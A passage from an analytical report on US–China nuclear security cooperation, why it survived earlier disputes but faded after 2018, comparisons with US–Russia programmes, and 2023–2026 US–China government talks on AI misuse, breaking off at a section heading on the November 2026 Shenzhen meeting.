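None of these measures ended nuclear security cooperation, and no public NNSA order did so. The evidence of Chinese reluctance comes mainly from talks about nuclear strategy. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on semi-official meetings on that subject. It stopped funding them in 2019 because fewer Chinese were taking part and Beijing would not agree to an official version, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore laboratory.

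American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, the first since 2019, according to *US calls on China to ‘help avert unconstrained arms race’* (Wang). *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that China then declined to schedule another meeting and gave no substantive answer to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks.

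These were refusals to discuss China's own arsenal, a much more sensitive subject than keeping uranium from terrorists, and they do not show that China withdrew from the nuclear security dialogue. Thorpe (2026), a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), offers a simpler explanation. When relations are bad, any official meeting can turn into an argument about something else, so officials find it risky to meet at all. If so, the dialogue could have ended without anyone deciding to end it, because neither side wanted a fourth round enough to arrange one.

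### China's warheads and fast reactors

American officials found it harder to treat China's civil nuclear industry as separate from its weapons once the arsenal started growing. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China now has more than 600 warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

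China may not have enough plutonium for 1,000 warheads. At 4 kilograms each, they would need 4 tonnes, and outside estimates put China's military stock at about 2.9 tonnes. The 4-kilogram figure is an assumption, and designers can use highly enriched uranium in place of some of the plutonium. But a gap of that size would give China a reason to make more plutonium.

Fast reactors could supply plutonium that is very suitable for weapons. Unlike ordinary power reactors, they do not use water to slow the neutrons, and operators can make the plutonium by surrounding the core with uranium-238. Operators can also use this plutonium as reactor fuel, so an outsider who sees only the reactor cannot tell which use they intend.

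Pan describes long-standing American worries that China would use civil nuclear plants to produce weapons material or adapt American power-reactor technology for naval vessels. CGN was also developing floating power stations, which the US government feared would help the Chinese military in the East and South China Seas.

This suspicion affected the China Institute of Atomic Energy, NNSA's partner in the reactor conversions. The institute also had an experimental fast reactor, which it opened to the US Energy Department in 2014 for joint materials tests. Any project with the institute probably became harder to defend in Washington, even one that removed HEU from a poorly guarded university.

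China maintains that its nuclear power programme is peaceful. It also argues that the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, should make large cuts before asking China to accept limits. The point about warhead numbers is fair, and a country with 59 power reactors has an ordinary reason to want fast reactors, which get more energy from uranium. But neither argument establishes where the plutonium from the fast reactors will go.

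A larger arsenal also means more material to guard. Pan argues that the United States is safer when Beijing has full control of its warheads and fissile material. That is true whatever China intends to do with them, but it is hard to argue to a Congress that sees the same warheads as a threat.

### The Track II dialogue

The unofficial talks began in 2018, the year of the last official round. NTI, an American think tank, organises them with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, the state body that runs the Beijing centre. Both Chinese organisations had sent people to the official dialogue in 2017 and 2018. Some of the same Chinese institutions therefore still take part, but NTI has taken the place of the US government.

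The two sides met in 2022, and in January 2024 they held their first in-person meeting since the pandemic. According to NTI (2024), they discussed cyberattacks on nuclear sites, the security of new reactor designs and China's draft atomic energy law.

In October 2025, more than 20 experts from NTI and Chinese institutions met in Beijing. NTI (2025) lists the strategic research centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics among the participants. The academy is the weapons laboratory whose scientists had stayed away from the joint work at the Beijing centre. Its policy researchers were willing to talk unofficially, but this was much more limited than working together on how to protect a warhead storage site.

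The latest meeting was at the Beijing centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. The experts discussed artificial intelligence at nuclear sites, the security of new reactors, and international rules. Thorpe reports what they agreed on:

- People should remain involved in every decision that nuclear sites make with AI.
- The IAEA should have the money and authority to govern the use of AI in nuclear security.
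- Countries that are new to nuclear power should make training in AI safety a priority.
- Small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections, will need extra protection that cancels out much of their cost advantage.
- Armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities.

The experts thought AI could help sites test their defences against more realistic attacks and track material in transit. They also worried that it would make mistakes, help hackers, or lead staff to rely on it too much.

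The experts agreed that nuclear facilities should always be off limits to military attack. The Americans among them said this a year after American aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, which shows how little such talks bind a government. The participants also identified next steps for the two governments, but NTI's announcement does not list them.

NTI says that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". NTI has an interest in the subject because it runs the remaining talks, but its description fits the public record. Its July meeting is the clearest sign that Chinese institutions still want contact.

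### Proposals for revival

Proposals for renewed cooperation differ in what they would revive. Pan wants a cautious partnership in civil nuclear research, limited to technologies that are not yet commercial and have little military use. Such a partnership would avoid some of the disputes over stolen designs but would not directly address terrorism.

In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) focuses on nuclear arsenals. She recommends that the United States make better use of its crisis hotlines with Russia and China, and that the three countries discuss capping certain weapons at equal numbers. She also wanted Washington to accept a one-year extension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, but the treaty expired in February 2026.

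Petrovics considers two objections to cooperation. American sceptics say that China and Russia have not kept their agreements, so the United States should not limit itself for partners it cannot trust. Others doubt that China and Russia are still willing to cooperate, because Washington left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, withdrew from a missile treaty in 2019 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. She replies that even imperfect cooperation slowed the growth of arsenals and made sanctions more effective.

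The objection about trust is serious for arms control but matters much less for nuclear security. If China promised to train its guards and then neglected them, the United States would be no worse off than if it had never asked. Critics of the Beijing centre raised more relevant objections, about its cost and about know-how reaching China's weapons plants. Washington could address both by leaving China to pay and choosing work in other countries, such as replacing the fuel in Syria's research reactor.

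At the third official round, the two sides agreed on a list of work, including further reactor conversions. Much of it is unfinished, so a fourth round would be a modest way to start. American voters might not object. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80 percent of registered voters said working with China on catastrophic threats, including nuclear risks and bioterrorism, was in the US national security interest. But people tend to agree with such general statements, and the poll does not show whether they would support paying for equipment in Beijing.

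US and Chinese leaders have returned to other nuclear subjects, but not to cooperation against nuclear terrorism. Donald Trump said he had discussed arms control with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, although the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* found few details of his proposal. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to the text Global Times published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

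The declaration does not mention terrorism or the protection of nuclear material. It also gives no date for the dialogue, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release ‘peace declaration’ from unprecedented summit*. Officials could still put nuclear security on the agenda, since uranium theft is one way nuclear weapons can spread, but by December 2026 there was no public sign that they had.

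## Why the programmes survived earlier disputes and not the later rivalry

Neither government has explained why the nuclear security work survived several serious disputes but declined after 2018. Scholars and officials have suggested at least eight reasons, but most of them fit the dates poorly.

### What happened after five disputes

The table shows what each programme did in the year or so after a major dispute.

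| Dispute | Ports | Training and the Beijing centre | Research reactors | Contact between leaders or officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001: an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | No joint programme yet | No centre yet | No joint project yet | Weapons-laboratory exchanges stay closed |
| January 2010: Washington approves arms sales to Taiwan | Work at Yangshan continues | Presidents agree on the centre in April; officials sign the memorandum in January 2011 | Laboratories agree on a test facility in September | President Hu attends the first summit in April |
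| May 2014: the United States indicts five Chinese officers for hacking | Chinese customs takes over Yangshan around the end of the year | Construction continues | Ghana asks for help in 2014; Chinese staff unload the prototype's old fuel in 2015 | Presidents announce an annual dialogue in September 2015 |
| July 2016: a tribunal rejects Chinese claims in the South China Sea | Already under Chinese control | Americans teach a computer security course in the autumn | Joint team replaces Ghana's core | Second round of the dialogue in May 2017 |
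| July 2018: the United States imposes large tariffs | Already under Chinese control | Joint course in July 2019 | Nigeria's new core starts up in November | No known round |

The 2001 collision is almost no test of whether the programmes could survive a dispute, because the main ones did not exist yet and the September attacks soon changed American priorities. The disputes of 2010, 2014 and 2016 are better tests, and no programme stopped after any of them. In the year after the Taiwan arms sale, the two governments agreed on the Beijing centre and the reactor test facility. In March 2011 they set up a new working group on radioactive sources, according to Pregenzer. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, launched a series of US–China workshops on nuclear security in 2014 with NNSA's support, though it is unclear whether that was before or after the hacking indictments.

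China retaliated over Taiwan by suspending military exchanges in 2010, and over the indictments by suspending a joint working group on cybersecurity in 2014. It did not retaliate against the nuclear security programmes.

Einhorn (2020) gives a less favourable account in *US Nonproliferation Cooperation with Russia and China*. He writes that Beijing tended to cooperate when relations with Washington were good and to hold back when it was angry, for instance over major arms sales to Taiwan. He had first-hand experience, since he asked China for the laboratory exchanges in 1994 as a State Department official. But he was describing nonproliferation as a whole, including Iran and North Korea, and what happened in 2010 does not fit his description. Chinese anger seems to have affected nuclear security cooperation less than other nonproliferation work.

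After the 2018 tariffs, joint teams finished their work on the reactor in Nigeria and taught more courses, but there was no further round of the dialogue and no major new project on the public record.

This choice of disputes makes the programmes look somewhat more resilient than they were. It leaves out the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which harmed laboratory exchanges that were already failing. A year is also a short time in which to look for a dispute's effects, which may take two or three years to appear because officials who lose interest in a programme often let its current contracts run out.

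### What counts as survival

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, counts nuclear cooperation between great powers as a success if they have reached an agreement, even an unspoken one, and are keeping to it. That definition suits treaties that forbid something, because a country can comply by doing nothing, but it suits joint work badly. The agreement on training customs officers at Qinhuangdao is formally still in force, but few people would call it a success if no American has taught there for years.

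Through every dispute from 2010 to 2019, teams carried on with projects they had already started, but the governments stopped agreeing on large new projects. The official cooperation did not survive the later rivalry, though the monitors at Yangshan, the Beijing centre and the converted reactors outlasted it.

In October 2020, Einhorn described an intermediate stage in which some working-level technical contacts had persisted, but the senior bodies that used to oversee and steer the cooperation no longer met. Engineers in that position can finish existing tasks but cannot commit their governments to new ones. A good explanation therefore has to account for why the governments left existing work alone and why they stopped adding to it.

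### The Russian comparison

The United States did similar work with Russia on a far larger scale. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian nuclear sites could not pay for proper security, and thieves stole material from some of them. In 1992 the United States began funding the Nunn-Lugar programme to help protect the sites. The two countries strengthened buildings, trained and equipped guards, installed systems to track nuclear material and moved the material to fewer places (Roth 2015, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*).

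American specialists eventually visited nearly all of Russia's permanent storage sites for nuclear weapons. They insisted on seeing a site before, during and after the work to make sure nobody had misused the money or installed the equipment badly. The programmes in China after 2001 never involved such sites.

Under a separate deal, the United States bought 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads after it had been diluted into reactor fuel. That was enough for about 20,000 bombs by GAO's planning figure. By comparison, the conversions in Ghana and Nigeria removed about 2 kilograms.

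The relationship took years to break down. Russia's security service suspected that the Americans were using their visits to gather intelligence, and officials in Moscow resented being treated as recipients of aid. In 2013 Russia refused to renew the original agreement, which it considered unequal. The replacement agreement left out the defence ministry, which ended the work at warhead storage sites.

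Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Washington suspended cooperation on nuclear energy that month, and in May the Energy Department barred Russian scientists from research at its laboratories. Washington wanted to keep the security work, but Russia announced in October that it would no longer take part in the Nuclear Security Summits, and in December it ended most American-funded security work at its nuclear sites. The United States had been budgeting about $100 million a year for nuclear security and nonproliferation work in Russia.

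Not everything stopped. In the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Matthew Bunn lists what continued in January 2015:

- returning Russian-supplied highly enriched uranium (HEU) from other countries
- strengthening regulations with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator
- improving security at a few sites outside the defence ministry and the state nuclear company, Rosatom
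- finishing a few projects with Rosatom, including three facilities with small amounts of bomb-usable material

Much of the remaining cooperation ended later. In autumn 2016, Moscow suspended an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium and terminated another on converting research reactors (Hecker 2016). The two countries' common position on Iran and North Korea broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues 2024).

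The table sets this record beside the two kinds of American work with China.

| | Weapons-laboratory exchanges with China | Nuclear security work with China | Nuclear security work with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main years | 1994–1999 | 2001–2019 | 1992–2014 |
| American effort | About two full-time scientists at each of three laboratories | About $19 million at Shanghai and a reported $31 million at the Beijing centre, among other costs | About $100 million a year near the end |
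| Most sensitive places involved | Weapons laboratories | A civilian nuclear institute | Warhead storage sites |
| Dispute before the end | Accusations of spying | Rivalry over trade, technology and arms | Crimea and eastern Ukraine |
| What continued | Unofficial talks, years later | Chinese-run equipment and training; unofficial talks | HEU returns and work with the regulator, for a time |

### A shared enemy

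The most familiar explanation is that China and the United States feared the same terrorists. Petrovics argues more broadly that nuclear cooperation serves the great powers' own interests even when they distrust one another. McDonnell advises diplomats to stress common threats. If a shared enemy were the main cause, cooperation should begin when the threat appears and last about as long as the threat.

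Shared fear of terrorism fits the start of the cooperation but not its end. After September 2001 the Americans had a new reason to work with Chinese nuclear scientists, which David Huizenga of NNSA called "a different angle" in an interview with the journalist Richard Stone for the article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. The terrorist threat remained when the cooperation ended in 2018, although fear may have eased a little because Islamic State was losing its territory in Iraq and Syria around then. UN officials were very worried about nuclear terrorism again in 2026, but the official work has not resumed.

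Russia also poses a problem for this explanation. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that Russia and the United States both wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but Moscow often ranked nonproliferation below helping friendly states, making money and thwarting American aims. A common enemy gave the governments a reason to cooperate, but each could still decide that other goals mattered more.

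### Little military sensitivity

McDonnell, who offers the most carefully developed theory, argues that great powers are more likely to keep cooperating when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. He cites nuclear security agreements as good examples of cooperation that benefits neither side disproportionately.

His evidence comes from three Cold War cases, chosen to include failures as well as successes. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft fly over each other's territory to look for preparations for war. The Soviet Union refused two weeks later. From 1958 the two countries stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban, but they could not agree on how to detect cheating, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Between 1964 and 1966 they settled a dispute over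 nuclear weapons in NATO by largely keeping the existing arrangements, which cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

All three cases are American–Soviet, and none involved terrorists, so they support the theory only indirectly. Later events in China and Russia support it better. Zhang observed in 2016 that US–China cooperation had advanced in every area except the military one, and the weapons-laboratory exchanges have never officially resumed. In Russia, cooperation ended in the order one would expect if military sensitivity matters. Work with the defence ministry ended first, then work across the weapons complex, while work with the civilian regulator continued.

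McDonnell also recommends inspections thorough enough to catch cheating but not so thorough that they become a way of spying. The Russian security service's objections to American visits show why that limit matters. China avoided the problem at Yangshan by keeping the scanning data, and the Americans accepted weaker oversight as a result.

The theory that low sensitivity protected the programmes has two difficulties. First, Russia let Americans into some of its most sensitive sites for years, so a government that badly needs help may put up with a great deal. Second, training guards in Beijing was no more useful to China's armed forces in 2019 than in 2016, but American officials had come to trust China's civilian nuclear industry less. The theory can allow for this by including perceived sensitivity, but that risks circular reasoning, in which any programme that stops must have become sensitive.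 Low sensitivity is a good explanation of which work the governments chose but a weaker one of when it ended.

### Personal ties between specialists

According to Bunn, personal relationships among scientists and engineers often gave the American and Russian governments a back channel for overcoming problems. Pan describes similar ties with China. From the late 1980s, Chinese specialists spent months or years training at American laboratories and the nuclear regulator, then rose to senior posts at home and introduced American methods.

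Even the oldest and closest ties between specialists did not protect cooperation. American and Russian specialists had worked together for two decades when Moscow ended most of their projects. Los Alamos had been in contact with Chinese weapons scientists since 1978, but that contact collapsed in 1999. The Energy Department's letters of May 2014 show how easily a government can override such ties.

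The ties did improve the work. In the 1990s Russian experts found a serious bug in American accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records. Long acquaintance also made it easier to keep talking unofficially after 2018, since some of the same Chinese institutions took part, but scientists with contacts in Beijing still need permission to travel.

### Summits and deadlines

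Zhang credited the Nuclear Security Summits with much of China's progress. If he was right, projects should have clustered before each summit, and new ones should have become rarer after the summits ended. The record fits this fairly well. In the six weeks before the last summit, officials held the first round of the annual dialogue, opened the Beijing centre and converted the prototype reactor. There is no public record of an equally large new project afterwards.

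The Russian case also offers some support. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin met in Bratislava and agreed on a plan to improve security at Russian sites by 2008. Roth considers the years that followed arguably the most successful of the whole effort, and Russia let the work continue past the deadline.

The summits seem to have prompted officials to start projects more than they sped up the work. The Beijing centre opened almost six years after the presidents agreed to it. Yangshan, a smaller job that was not a summit project, took a little over six years from the first joint statement. Summits also could not keep countries cooperating when relations were bad, because a leader could stay away, as Putin did in 2016. The conversions in Ghana and Nigeria continued after the last summit, so officials could finish a project without another summit as a deadline.

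This explanation accounts for the shortage of new projects better than the others do. It also counts against blaming everything on the rivalry of 2018, because the summits ended two years earlier, as their organisers had planned.

### American money and Chinese control

Critics in Washington complained that China could afford to pay for its own security. Their complaint suggests that the cooperation depended on American money. If it did, the work should have been strongest where the United States paid most.

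The Russian case contradicts this. The United States spent far more in Russia, and the spending became a grievance. Bunn told PRI (2015) that during the Ukraine crisis it was no longer politically possible to present Russia as "a weak country that needs US help". Washington was also cutting the funding by then, but money left over from earlier years would have paid for much more work if Russia had allowed it.

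Cost-sharing does not explain why China's customs service still operates the system at Yangshan while Panama's Megaports scanned hardly any containers, because both countries paid so little. China paid just over 1 percent of the cost of Yangshan, and Panama paid even less for one of its ports, about $73,000. NNSA believed that countries which helped to pay felt more responsible for the equipment, but China's case shows that a partner can stay committed without a large contribution.

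A better explanation is that Chinese customs wanted the system and had the staff and suppliers to run it. GAO describes a similar case in the Netherlands, where the government replaced four American monitors at Rotterdam with more than 40 of its own. In Russia, by contrast, some sites let American equipment fall into disrepair, and the government did not increase its own spending where the United States had withdrawn funding.

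Host-country control explains why the results lasted, but it may also have made the cooperation easier to end. A customs service that can run its own monitors needs American advisers less. Some Russian experts argued in 2014 that the joint work had achieved all its objectives. Americans disagreed, especially about the risk of theft by employees.

### Trade and reactor sales

On the commercial explanation, China accepted American advice on nuclear matters partly to get American technology. Einhorn recounts that in the 1990s China agreed to give up nuclear cooperation with Iran in exchange for President Clinton's approval of reactor sales. Pan argues that such diplomacy opened the way for Westinghouse's later business in China. If the bargain also covered nuclear security, cooperation should have weakened once Washington restricted nuclear trade.

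The Russian case shows how American restrictions on nuclear exports could have led to the end of the annual dialogue with China. In 2014 the United States cut off the nuclear energy cooperation that Russia valued. Russia then cut off most of the security cooperation that the United States valued, which Roth found unsurprising. Washington restricted civil nuclear exports to China in October 2018, and the annual dialogue was not held again. Einhorn adds that American sanctions on Chinese military entities in 2018 and on China General Nuclear in 2019 provoked strong reactions in Beijing.

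There is no public evidence, however, that China ended the dialogue in retaliation. The known bargains concerned exports and Iran, and joint courses continued for at least nine months after the export policy. By then China could also build most reactor parts itself, so it had less to lose than in the 1990s. Retaliation remains a serious possibility, but the case for it depends heavily on the analogy with Russia.

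Disputes may also do most damage to the cooperation closest to them. China suspended military exchanges after the 2010 arms sale and cybersecurity talks after the 2014 hacking indictments, and the spying allegations of 1999 ended the laboratory exchanges. The 2018 restrictions concerned nuclear technology itself. But nuclear security work continued after the 2014 indictments, even though the US Justice Department said the hackers had broken into the nuclear company Westinghouse. The difference in 2018 was that Washington changed its policy towards the whole Chinese nuclear industry.

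### Work in other countries

Two rivals can remove HEU from a third country without opening their own sensitive sites. If that protects the cooperation, work in third countries should last longer than work on either rival's territory. Roth and Bunn both recommended more third-country work after Russia had closed its sites to most American projects, although they also wanted Russia and the United States to exchange visits to their nuclear facilities.

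Such work lasted a while longer. The United States and Russia kept planning to return HEU from Kazakhstan and Poland after the break in December 2014, and the Nigerian reactor conversion was among the last projects China and the United States completed together.

But the rivals may care about the third country's politics. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, American and Chinese scientists were helping to redesign a reactor at Arak so that it would make less plutonium. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and stopped helping to lead the project. In 2013 Russia joined the United States in pressing Syria to destroy its declared stock of 1,300 tons of chemical weapons agents. When it emerged that Syria had kept some chemical weapons and was still using them, Russia resisted the investigations to protect its ally. In Ghana and Nigeria, neither Beijing nor Washington had an ally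 to protect or an enemy to punish. These cases favour choosing countries over which the rivals have no quarrel, but doing so would not obviously help with Iran's reactor.

### Were the programmes just small or nearly finished?

Being small may have helped the work in China survive, but it was not enough protection, since the weapons-laboratory exchanges were smaller still and collapsed first. Einhorn explains that the decline in China was "much less dramatic" than in Russia largely because the work there had never been as extensive. A small programme also attracts fewer opponents, which may have helped at the ports.

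The point that some projects were nearly complete is harder to dismiss. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reported that joint work in Russia had been winding down for some time before the break. Most of the large equipment was already in place. Even so, the break left important work unfinished. According to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015), the two countries would not complete security upgrades at eight Rosatom sites with weapon-usable material.

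In China's case, the objection that the programmes survived because they were nearly finished applies to 2018 but not to 2010 or 2014. In 2010 the main projects had barely begun, and in 2014 the Beijing centre was still under construction. By 2018 the new core for Nigeria's reactor was close to ready, and stopping then would have wasted years of work and left highly enriched uranium in a dangerous region. The reactor's conversion is therefore weak evidence that the partnership was still healthy.

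Some work also ended because of budgets rather than rivalry. A proposed budget cut halted new Megaports worldwide, so the failure to expand beyond Yangshan should not be attributed to the rivalry. But a yearly meeting of officials costs very little, so budgets cannot explain the end of the annual dialogue.

### How much a handful of cases can show

The record is too limited to measure how much each of the eight possible causes contributed. If each cause is either present or absent, they can combine in 256 ways, but there are only three relationships to compare, or perhaps half a dozen cases if each programme in China counts separately. Those programmes are not independent, since the same two governments ran them in the same years. Several causes also changed at almost the same time. The summits ended in 2016, the main projects neared completion soon afterwards, and Washington restricted nuclear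 trade in 2018.

A few cases can still rule out strong claims, though it is much harder to show from them that something helped. Yangshan alone shows that a host country need not pay a large share of the cost, and one programme that ended despite a long friendship between its specialists shows that friendship is not enough.

The most defensible explanation is that the work survived disputes about other things because it had little military sensitivity, while presidential attention produced new projects. After the summits ended and Washington came to distrust China's whole nuclear industry, officials finished existing projects but had little reason to propose more. Government records on the missing fourth round of the dialogue could change this view. Trade would deserve much more weight if they showed that Beijing refused to meet because of the export restrictions, but lost interest among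 top leaders would be the better explanation if Washington never sent an invitation.

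## American and Chinese government talks on AI misuse, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China started few new nuclear security projects after their presidents stopped meeting about them, but their leaders have discussed AI often, in 2023 and 2024 and at three meetings in 2026. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They had not announced any joint project against terrorists or criminals who misuse AI, and neither had publicly assigned a budget or staff to the talks.

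A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's authority, such as a terrorist group or a criminal network. The table shows how often the governments mentioned misuse by such actors.

| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Misuse by non-state actors | Who led | Next AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | To hold talks on the risks | Not singled out | Presidents | No date |
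| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing specific | Americans raised misuse, including by China | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | No date |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | No | Presidents | No date |
| October 2025, Busan | No known commitment | No | Presidents | No date |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start an official dialogue | Named by US Treasury officials beforehand | Presidents; US Treasury prepared the visit | September, fixed later |
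| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | Not in the announcements | Presidents; US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier prepared the deal | November 2026 |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Accounts differ | Not in the public accounts | Presidents | No known date |

### Biden, Xi and the Geneva meeting

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides said they wanted to continue, but they did not meet again. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable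 that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The Geneva agenda largely explains why the meeting produced so little. The Americans complained about China's own misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. In the nuclear talks, by contrast, the two sides had discussed a danger from third parties. Before the meeting, American officials had also ruled out technical cooperation, so engineers had nothing to work on together.

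MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the makeup of the delegations. They want each side to send senior officials together with technical experts. That would help, but the experts would also need a task. Argonne and the China Institute of Atomic Energy made progress because both governments had asked them to design a reactor core.

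Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the clearest commitment on AI that the two countries had made, and probably an easy one, since neither government is known to have wanted AI to make that decision. The presidents did not set up a way to verify it. The commitment concerned each country's own arsenal, so it belongs to arms control and does not address terrorism.

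### The pause in 2025

One official advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found its attitude "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and concentrated on trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and American semiconductor companies. China's account listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries might cooperate, but no official talks on AI followed.

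### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The US government's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled a powerful model called Mythos. The model alarmed both the American and Chinese governments, and before Trump's visit to Beijing their officials privately discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the preparations, although a finance ministry is an unusual choice to lead talks on AI. He was already responsible for preparing the visit. His department was also helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

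Before the summit, Hass and Chan noted in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that Treasury officials had publicly said Trump and Xi would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". This is the closest the AI talks have come to the purpose of the nuclear programmes.

Bessent also had a competitive aim. He did not think the two countries would be having the discussions if China were ahead in AI, and he wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and spread them to the world. China had accepted American teaching on nuclear security when it was adopting methods that the Americans had used for decades. It has less reason to accept American teaching on AI, where it has leading companies of its own.

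Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. This was the newspaper's description of their concerns, so it does not show that the leaders agreed to act on them. The first talks were to take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

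### The Shanghai conference in July

China raised the subject more widely in July, when it hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The chair's statement covered the abuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. A chair's statement gives the host's view of a meeting and creates no obligations, so it is better evidence of what China wanted to discuss than of what the United States had accepted.

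China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them developing (Asia Times, 2026). The United States, by contrast, was opposing international rules. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) saw that summer's meetings as a sign that the two countries were diverging on how to govern AI. Any agreement on misuse would therefore probably have to come from direct talks between them.

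### The dialogue with two names

Officials planned the September talks as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), but the agenda also covered trade. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, on the weekend before the summit and called the meeting "very successful", as CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described the discussions as part of consultations on trade. The AI talks could therefore use a busy and well-established channel, but a dispute over tariffs could now stop them too.

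Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results, the American one in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
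| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably matters little, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. It would matter if officials started using the term only for the most powerful systems, because a criminal gang might do its damage with a cheaper system that the term would then exclude.

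More seriously, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

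Suppose a gang in a third country uses a Chinese AI model to attack American hospitals. Chinese officials might not regard this as an incident, because no Chinese system malfunctioned and no Chinese citizen was involved. American officials might want the gang's account records within hours. An officer on the AI channel would need instructions like those of a customs officer at Yangshan, who knew what reading would set off the alarm and what to do next.

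Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. In the reported remarks, he did not specify whose misuse he meant. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was presumably partly a complaint about American export controls.

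The same visit produced better evidence of cooperation against drug criminals. According to the fact sheet reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), Chinese police had arrested 21 citizens in August for making and distributing ingredients for illegal drugs, using information from American law enforcement. China's list mentions dozens of suspects caught in the two countries. The two governments can therefore still exchange tips about criminals and act on them, as they would need to do against a gang that misuses AI. However, drug control was part of the trade bargain in Busan, so China may have cooperated partly to get lower tariffs.

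Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards for AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, his chief science adviser, warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position rules out a world regulator, but not necessarily joint work against misuse. The two governments screened ports, refuelled reactors and built the Beijing centre under direct agreements, and no world body had power over either of them.

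### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

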